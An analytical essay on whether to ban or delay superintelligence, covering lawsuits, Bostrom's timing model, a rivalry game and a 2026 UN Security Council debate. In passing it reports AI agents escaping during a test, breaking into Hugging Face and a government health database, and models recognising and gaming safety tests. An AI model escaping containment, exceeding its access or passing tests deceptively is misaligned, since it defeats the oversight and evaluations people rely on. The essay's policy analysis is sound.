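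Those warnings are awkward for the companies, but they are better evidence of what the leaders believed than of how large the danger is. The plaintiffs also face a requirement that California's attorney general does not. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. No superintelligence exists yet, so Public Citizen and the other plaintiffs have not lost anything to one. However, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the plaintiffs may still be able to sue.

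If they win, the judge could order the companies to stop, and could later change the order if the facts changed. The order would in effect be a conditional ban on five developers, with a judge instead of a scientific panel. Judges are independent and used to weighing expert evidence, but a court hears only the cases that people bring, and the order would not bind other companies.

The lawyers Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the right to life obliges governments to act even without a new treaty. International human rights law requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives, not just to refrain from killing them. The three also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when harm could be serious and irreversible. They conclude that states must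 regulate AI now, since many experts see a real chance that it will cause human extinction.

The argument depends on the legal force of the precautionary principle. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary international law, which implies the process was incomplete. That case concerned seabed mining, and most of the law on precaution concerns the environment, so a court would have to extend it to AI. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects the right to life.

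Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, states would have a duty to reduce the danger but considerable freedom to choose how. Licences, inspections and limits on computation might all satisfy that duty. A government that did nothing would breach it, but one that allowed superintelligence under strict supervision could argue that it had complied.

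## Whether the benefits justify building before control is assured

If a superintelligence could save lives, a ban on building it would let people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the chance that the machine kills everybody, and finds that people alive today could benefit on balance even if that chance is high. This challenges the fifth step of the risk argument, which holds that nobody should take a serious chance of catastrophe when they could avoid it by not building, because on Bostrom's view not building also leads to deaths. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

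### Surgery or Russian roulette

Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but can expect to live just a few more months. A bypass operation may kill him, but if it works he gains many healthy years. He might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but he could die while waiting.

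The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their book on the danger of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that shared human goals to find cures for all diseases and make old people young again.

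A simple illustration shows how much risk this reasoning allows. Suppose people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 400 with it, and let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 400 > 40, which means *p* < 0.9.

The break-even chance of catastrophe is therefore 90 per cent. Bostrom's figure is 97 per cent because he assumes an average lifespan of 1,400 years instead of 400. People would live 1,400 years on average if they always died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07 per cent a year.

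In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against reading 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. It is only the level of risk at which building stops raising life expectancy, in a model that compares building now with never building. Most people would want a third option, building later, when it is safer.

### How long to wait

For a second illustration, take a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is close to the average of 18 per cent in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an old survey of experts that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, though the most-cited AI researchers in it gave only 8 per cent. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of people die each year. If developers launch now, each person alive today has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the launch. If they wait a year, only 99.25 per cent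 of people will live to see it, so the risk *q* has to be lower to give the same overall chance:

0.9925 × (1 − *q*) = 0.80, which means *q* ≈ 0.194.

A year's delay therefore benefits existing people on balance if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. This leaves out the value of the extra year itself, which is small compared with several centuries.

Bostrom's timing model extends this reasoning over many years. It assumes that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion each year, so a fall of 10 per cent would take a risk of 20 per cent to 18 per cent. These are some of the waiting times that maximise life expectancy:

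| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Higher risk justifies a longer wait before building, but faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten that wait. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk. Long waits make sense only when safety progress falls between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

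The first row is hard to accept, since it implies that launching at once is best even with an 80 per cent chance of killing everybody. That result depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 per cent annually, the answer changes from "at once" to "never" if the risk is 50 or 80 per cent and there is no safety progress.

The short waits depend on another assumption. In the model without discounting, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

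(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the speed of safety progress (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year). Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, so that people have 40 years left on average. The formula then gives 18.6 per cent, and a risk of 20 per cent falls to that level in eight months.

But 2.5 per cent is more than three times the real death rate. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and a constant rate puts many of those deaths in the next few years, which makes a short delay look far deadlier than it would be. If *m*₀ is 0.75 per cent, the formula gives 6 per cent, and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The wait would be closer to nine years if the death rate of people alive today rose to 1 per cent as they aged. This correction removes much of the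 reason to hurry, though not the case for building superintelligence eventually.

### People who are not yet born

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. He acknowledges this restriction and plans to lift it in later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the restriction striking because Bostrom's earlier writing helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously.

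The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient who refuses the operation dies of his disease, while humanity can refuse to build superintelligence and survive. Everyone alive today will still die, but their descendants can carry on. A failed launch would prevent those descendants from being born. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, that is a trillion people, more than 100 for each person alive now.

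One of Bostrom's readers illustrates the problem with two gambles. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets a very long life. In the second, a random 97 per cent of people are certain to die and the rest get the long life. Life expectancy is the same in both. Hardly anyone would agree to the second gamble, yet it is arguably better, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replies that killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He may be right, but that doesn't explain why the end of humanity should count for nothing.

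A better defence is that he does not think only existing people matter, and wanted to find out what follows from one part of morality before combining it with others. Governments also spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live in a thousand years. Another reader adds that if every possible future person counted equally, the billions alive today would carry almost no weight.

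But future people can change the result even if they count for less than people alive today. A third reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People who waited that long could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

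People who exist now also care about what happens after they die. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answers that people also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch. This is true, but an early launch that goes wrong kills the parents as well as the children.

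### Centuries of life that may never come

Nobody has reversed ageing in a human being, and Bostrom says he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 33 per cent.

However, doubt about the figure changes the break-even risk less than one might expect. Suppose a safe superintelligence would have only an even chance of extending life to 400 years, and otherwise people would still get 40. The average is then 220 years, and the break-even risk is still 82 per cent.

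The value people place on extra years makes more difference. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If a life ten times longer were worth only twice as much, the break-even risk in the first illustration would be 50 per cent instead of 90. Bostrom allows for some of this reluctance in his later models, where it lengthens the waits but does not make them very long at moderate risk.

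The model also leaves out some bad outcomes. Only rich people might get the treatment, although everyone would have borne the risk. A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator might keep people alive for centuries in conditions worse than death.

### Passengers who refuse

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to rise. He asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger can refuse, whereas most people have no way to refuse the risks that AI companies take.

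Five minutes is a trivial benefit, and Bostrom would presumably tell the driver to wait as well. But a larger benefit would not entitle the driver to ignore his passengers, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save her life. Häggström therefore wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which he thinks would amount to a total ban.

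Bostrom replies that the surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the gamble is useful whoever decides. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide on everyone else's behalf.

People's interests also differ so much that it is hard to decide for everyone at once. At the same 20 per cent risk, an 85-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year gains from a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by at least about 9 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut of about 0.05 points is enough. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would move faster.

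A dying patient could fairly object that a ban also decides for other people without their consent. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compares a ban that holds back a cure to pointing a gun at a surgeon to stop an operation. That would be terrible in an ordinary hospital, but if the surgeon's equipment had a one-in-five chance of blowing up the building, the other patients would be entitled to stop the operation, even though the patient on the table might die. They would also owe that patient a serious effort to find safer equipment.

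### If waiting does not make it safer

Delaying AI helps only if people use the time well. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives researchers longer to make AI safe but prolongs the danger from other technologies, such as engineered viruses, which a superintelligence might help to prevent. Delay can also make AI more dangerous. If chips keep improving during a pause, developers may be able to make a sudden leap when it ends, with little chance to learn from weaker systems first. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the risks from other technologies.

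A lack of safety progress is only a reason to stop waiting. Some people would take it as a reason to go ahead, as in the first row of Bostrom's table, but people can also stop waiting by giving up the project. Someone who gives any substantial weight to future generations would probably give it up if the risk stayed at 20 per cent.

It would also be very difficult to tell whether the risk was falling fast enough. A cut of 0.6 points is tiny compared with the disagreement among experts, whose group averages in the old survey ranged from 6 to 24 per cent. Bostrom partly deals with this in a model where developers don't know the risk and test the system repeatedly. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which is more sensible than fixing a date in advance. But he assumes the tests usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

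In that model, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80 per cent of the time. A real system that recognised the tests might pass all of them. Developers would then launch early because of the same ability that made the system dangerous. The model therefore needs tests that a system cannot recognise or deliberately pass.

### Studying the real system

Another argument for continuing is that researchers can't make a system safe until they have it to study. Before then, they have to work with weaker models and guess which methods will still apply. Once the system exists, they can examine its weights, provoke it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting sudden improvement in safety research a "safety windfall".

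His more detailed model assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after a capable system exists, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build a capable system quickly and then take their time before releasing it. In a scenario where such a system is five years away by default, the best plan would be to build it immediately, study it for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years early. If the risk of killing everyone started at 20 per cent, it would still be about 10.5 per cent at launch.

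The broad idea is plausible, since OpenAI used what it learned from the July break-in to change its training. But the rates of 70 and 25 per cent are assumed, and the recommendation to hurry depends on safety work being much slower beforehand.

The break-in also exposes a flaw in the plan. Bostrom's model puts all the danger from the system at launch, when developers deploy it widely, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. If a system can escape while people are studying it, developers take on part of the risk before they get the benefits.

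Safety research needs capable systems, but it can use ones that people can still contain. Developers could build a system slightly more capable than the last, study it until they know how to control it, and only then build the next. This would be slower than Bostrom suggests, and it might miss dangers that appear only in a much stronger system. But it would provide better evidence than theory alone, without requiring anyone to build the most dangerous system first.

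Pausing just before launch also has problems. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that slowing down at the very end may be sensible but is risky. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. People might pause too early, find it pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Officials might impose rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. A short pause might also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully and prepare for it in advance, since people are unlikely to do either well in a hurry.

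### Benefits people would lose now

People who find talk of living for centuries far-fetched may still worry that a ban could slow medicine and science. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake. He argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance research and lower costs for families. He considers these benefits already tangible and the dire risks mostly speculative, and wants safety research to proceed alongside development.

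If a ban delayed by one year a treatment that would save 100,000 people annually, about 100,000 people would die who could have lived. Campaigners for a ban should count those deaths, just as they ask developers to count the risk of building these systems.

But Castro compares the benefits of present systems with the risks of future ones. The tangible benefits come from AI that already exists, and a ban limited to future superintelligence would not remove them. The breakthroughs he hopes more capable systems will bring are predictions, just as the risks are. His objection is stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill, which may forbid some current models and would pause development of other advanced ones.

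Doing safety research alongside development does not guarantee that the research keeps up. If it falls behind, somebody has to slow development, and Castro does not say when that should happen.

### What narrower systems could supply

Much of the dispute would disappear if AI that people can control could provide most of the same benefits. The futurist David Wood thinks it can. In his view, the economic and humanitarian gains leaders hope for do not require AI with the most dangerous features.

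There is already good evidence for some of the benefits in medicine. In the lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), Häggström (2025) cites two studies in *Nature* which suggest that AI may become better than doctors at diagnosis. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used an AI system to screen for breast cancer found 29 per cent more cancers, with 44 per cent less work reading the scans. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, which helps biologists look for new drugs. Neither system could take over, and the people in charge of them could switch them off.

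A narrow system such as AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein, but it can't decide which disease to study, design an experiment, or change the plan when a result is surprising. A general AI agent can do more of this work but is harder to control. Many systems are possible between AlphaFold and a superintelligence, however. A hospital could use a general agent that designs experiments inside a closed network and needs a person's approval before ordering any materials. It would work more slowly than an unrestricted agent, but much of medical research is slow for other reasons. Bostrom himself expects clinical trials and the time needed to reach patients worldwide to delay the benefits of AI just short of the superhuman level. Trials would presumably delay a superintelligence's cures as well.

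The main uncertainty is whether narrower AI systems could slow ageing. If they could, building superintelligence before control is assured would be much harder to justify. Suppose they gave people 360 of the 400 years in the first illustration. The break-even risk of building superintelligence would then fall from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. Far fewer people would also die during the wait. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, because existing people would lose less by waiting that long than by waiting ten years at present death rates.

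One of Bostrom's readers complains that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although it would greatly change his conclusion. Bostrom answers that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible, when the available AI is most useful. It is an equally good reason to use the AI that people can already control to work on ageing before building AI that they can't control.

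Nobody has shown whether narrower systems would be enough. During ten years of trying them, people would die whom a successful superintelligence would have saved, perhaps a very large number. If the narrower systems fell short, people alive then could still build a superintelligence, with ten more years of safety research to rely on.

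## Rival developers and the UN Security Council debate of September 2026

People who want to continue often argue that ten years of trying narrower systems would achieve little if somebody else built a superintelligence in the second year. Governments argued over this point at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the council for international rules on AI and the United States told it not to create them.

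### What the Council heard

France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

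Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing that information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

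Neither man asked for a ban on developing superintelligence itself. Both had called for slower development about a week earlier, and their companies had released new models since. Both told the Council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat.

Britain and France accepted what the executives said. In ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, says the companies are admitting that they can't be left to prevent a disaster on their own. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global safety standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said countries must regulate AI now. France also had to explain why a body responsible for peace and security should deal with AI. It answered that AI gives more people access to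 expertise that could help them make weapons, which is a concern more about people misusing AI they control than about AI that nobody controls.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about controlling AI are "not a reason to pause its further development" and do not justify new global institutions to restrain it. He wanted allies to share in the technology's benefits. President Trump had said the day before that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. Kratsios rejected a pause and a global regulator together, but a government could refuse to give the UN any power and still agree to a pause directly with its main rival. He also needed to say how serious a worry about control would have to be to justify a pause.

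China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported global governance of AI with the UN as its main channel. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI's risks, and wanted people to keep the final decision over military uses. He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and attacked exclusive technological blocs. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China also wanted companies to accept public oversight.

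Fu and Kratsios held very different views on who should make the rules, but neither proposed a halt. Fu also encouraged open-source AI, which helps countries that can't afford to build their own. But no government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, so open-source AI would make the rules Fu wanted harder to enforce.

### What Trump and Xi agreed that week

Xi Jinping began a three-day visit to Washington on the day of the Council meeting. The White House said afterwards that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and would open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Wu (2026),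 in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the small steps were important.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approved every strike without reviewing it would arguably satisfy the wording. Bessent stressed that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, which may be why it was possible. The dispute over advanced AI chips, which affects who leads in AI, remained unresolved.

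An incident channel is useful after an accident, but it doesn't show either country whether the other is training a more powerful model. Governments also can't report an incident until the company involved discovers it, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The rivalry argument

The argument for continuing because of rivals runs as follows.

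1. If a careful developer stops, a less careful one will build the system anyway.
2. The system will be more dangerous if the less careful developer builds it first.
3. So the careful developer should continue.

In November, Bessent applied this argument to countries, saying that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

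A simple game shows what the argument assumes. Two developers each decide whether to stop or continue. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if only one continues and 20 per cent if both do, because a race leaves less time for safety work. A developer that continues alone gains 5 points from its lead, and the other loses 15 from falling behind. The numbers are invented, and their exact values matter much less than their order.

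If A continues alone, it gets 5 − 10 = −5, and B gets −15 − 10 = −25. If both continue, neither gains a lead and each gets −20. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| **A continues** | −5, −25 | −20, −20 |

A does better by doing whatever B does. If B stops, A gets 0 by stopping and −5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −20 by continuing and −25 by stopping. The same is true for B, so both would stop if each could verify that the other had.

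Without verification, A has to guess whether B will stop. Let *q* be the probability that B stops. Stopping is worth −25(1 − *q*) to A, and continuing is worth −5*q* − 20(1 − *q*), so stopping is better only if *q* is more than one half. If each thinks the other is more likely than not to cheat, they will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

The result changes if the lead is worth 30 points instead of 5. Continuing alone then pays 30 − 10 = 20, so A continues whatever B does. Learning that B has stopped only makes continuing more attractive. Inspection could still help in this case, but as a threat. Suppose there is a probability *c* that B discovers A's cheating and resumes work in time to wipe out the lead. Cheating is then worth

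20(1 − *c*) − 20*c* = 20 − 40*c*,

which is worse than stopping if *c* is above one half.

A player who thinks the danger is small is much harder to deter. If A puts both probabilities of catastrophe at a tenth of the figures above, continuing alone is worth 29 and a race only −2, so B would have to catch A about 94 per cent of the time. This may be a bigger obstacle than distrust, because inspectors can count chips and measure computation but can't change how dangerous a leader thinks AI is. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, and that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

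The rivalry argument fails completely in a version of the game where both developers know that nobody could control the system. A lead would then be worth nothing, because the winner could not use the machine for its own ends, and the developer left behind would face only the danger that both share.

| Value of the lead | Cost of being left behind | A's best choice if B stops | A's best choice if B continues |
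|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | Stop (0 against −5) | Continue (−20 against −25) |
| 30 | 15 | Continue (20 against 0) | Continue (−20 against −25) |
| 0, since nobody could control the system | 0 | Stop (0 against −10) | Stop (−10 against −20) |

In the last row, A should stop even if B carries on, because a second uncontrolled machine would not protect anyone from the first. This is close to Aguirre's claim that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The rivalry argument works only if the builder has a decent chance of controlling what it builds, so anyone who uses it to justify building a system they expect to lose control of contradicts themselves. Developers disagree about which row describes their situation, and a developer who is optimistic about control can pressure a pessimistic one into racing.

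Altman told the Council that competing countries have sometimes come together over a powerful new technology, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He is right, but countries have kept such agreements more reliably when they could catch each other cheating. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

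### How far behind the rivals are

The risk a careful developer takes by stopping depends on how soon others would catch up. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity in October.

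Both figures cover published models and don't show how far ahead the leading companies' unreleased models are, or how close the companies are to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the same week of September, so if one of them stopped alone, the other would probably be the first rival to benefit. A company that cites China as the reason it can't pause may be more worried about a competitor in the same city.

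Suppose instead that all the leading closed developers stopped together for three months from 3 December. If the Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would reach roughly the leaders' level in early March, and nobody would have gone beyond it in the meantime. The leaders would lose their lead but would not fall behind, and the world's most advanced systems would arrive about three months later than otherwise. The delay might be longer, because followers often learn from the leaders' models and would have no new ones to copy.

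Three months of safety work would probably reduce the danger only a little. In Bostrom's model, if a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, it would be 19.5 per cent after three months and 19.0 per cent after six. If the risk halves each year, it would be 16.8 per cent after three months and 14.1 per cent after six. The work would make a rival's system safer only if the developer that stopped shared what it had learned and the rival used it.

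A halt of this length would be more useful for specific jobs. A company could switch on monitoring it had left off, invite outsiders to attack its containment, and repeat the tests its models had recognised as tests. It could also use its existing models to find and repair flaws in other people's software before models equally skilled at hacking became public. The best point in Bessent's favour is that six or seven months is a valuable head start for that work, and stopping development would use it up. But companies could keep using existing models for defence during a halt.

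OpenAI delayed some of its training after the July break-in and still released Astra on 3 September, which suggests that a developer can manage a short pause. Altman could fairly tell the Council that his company had slowed down on its own before.

A halt of a few months could also give governments time to negotiate. Trump and Xi met in September and November, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they expected to meet again in December. But a halt that short could not show that anyone can control a superintelligence, and a company that planned to resume in March regardless of what it found would have given up its lead for very little.

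Bessent's own view of China weakens his case for haste. He thinks Chinese companies are "probably many years behind" in building their own chips and the systems around them. If so, they might struggle to get far past the point where the Americans stopped, and the United States could halt for longer than three months without falling far behind. But Chinese developers have come within three months of the leaders despite having worse chips, so it would be rash to count on chips holding them back.

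### Whether a duty lapses when others will breach it

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with more enthusiasm.

People who think the duty lapses would tell George to take the job, because the point of refusing to make a weapon is to have fewer weapons in the world, and his refusal would lead to more. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reasoned similarly when he said it would help nobody if his company stopped training models while its competitors went ahead.

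But George's laboratory has only one vacancy, so by taking it he keeps the other man out. A developer that builds a dangerous system does not usually stop its rival from building one. It adds a second system, and its progress may push the rival to hurry. In the game above, A's decision to join B raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent. To justify continuing, A would have to show that its presence makes B's system safer, or that its own system would protect people against B's. Both are possible, but A cannot infer either from the fact that B is less careful.

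The opposite view is that the duty is unchanged, because it concerns what a developer does to other people. Häggström's taxi driver could not defend jumping the drawbridge without his passengers' consent by saying that the next taxi would have done the same. The excuse also works equally well for every developer. If two developers each build because they expect the other to, both predictions come true, and on the first view neither developer has done wrong, even if the result is a catastrophe that both could have avoided.

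This view is hard to hold when the stakes are high enough. If a careful developer could prevent a catastrophe by staying ahead of its rivals, refusing to build might keep its conscience clean while leaving everyone else in danger. Williams thought George might be right to refuse, but he was arguing against the idea that only results matter, and nobody in his example expects the other chemist to cause a global catastrophe.

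Thomas Hobbes took a position between the two in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that someone who keeps the rules when nobody else does makes himself a prey to others, so he does not always have to act on them. But he must still want the rules to be followed, and must seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that cannot safely stop alone would have a duty to bring about conditions in which everyone can stop. It could promise publicly to stop if named rivals did, let inspectors into its data centres, and support laws that would bind both it and the others.

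This third view fits the first row of the table best, where both sides would stop if they trusted each other. But a company can seek an agreement for years while building the machine the agreement was supposed to prevent. The view also doesn't excuse building in the last row, where a developer expects that nobody will be able to control its system. That developer has a duty not to build the system whatever its rivals do, because it has nothing to gain from building it first and so no reason to wait for them before stopping.

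### Whether the companies mean it

If developers have a duty to seek agreement, it matters whether Altman and Amodei were seeking it. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators questioned the two companies' motives, saying they appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules in a market without regulation.

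Altman had already told the Council that AI companies in San Francisco must not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments answerable to their people should shape those decisions. Amodei had told it that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that the risks were bigger than any one company.

That answers part of the charge, since a company that wanted only to write its own rules would have no obvious reason to ask for outside verification of its models. But international standards can also suit large companies, which can afford to comply more easily than small ones and often supply the experts who draft the standards. Amodei also promoted Anthropic while warning the Council, saying the company believes it has the industry's best record of preventing these risks.

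The companies could be right whatever their motives. Smoking would still cause cancer if a tobacco company warned people about it only to avoid lawsuits. Motives matter more when the companies ask people to trust their promises, because a company that promises to slow down "as much as necessary" also decides how much is necessary. It is hard to say what would have broken that promise, and releasing new models within a week of calling for a slower pace did not break it.
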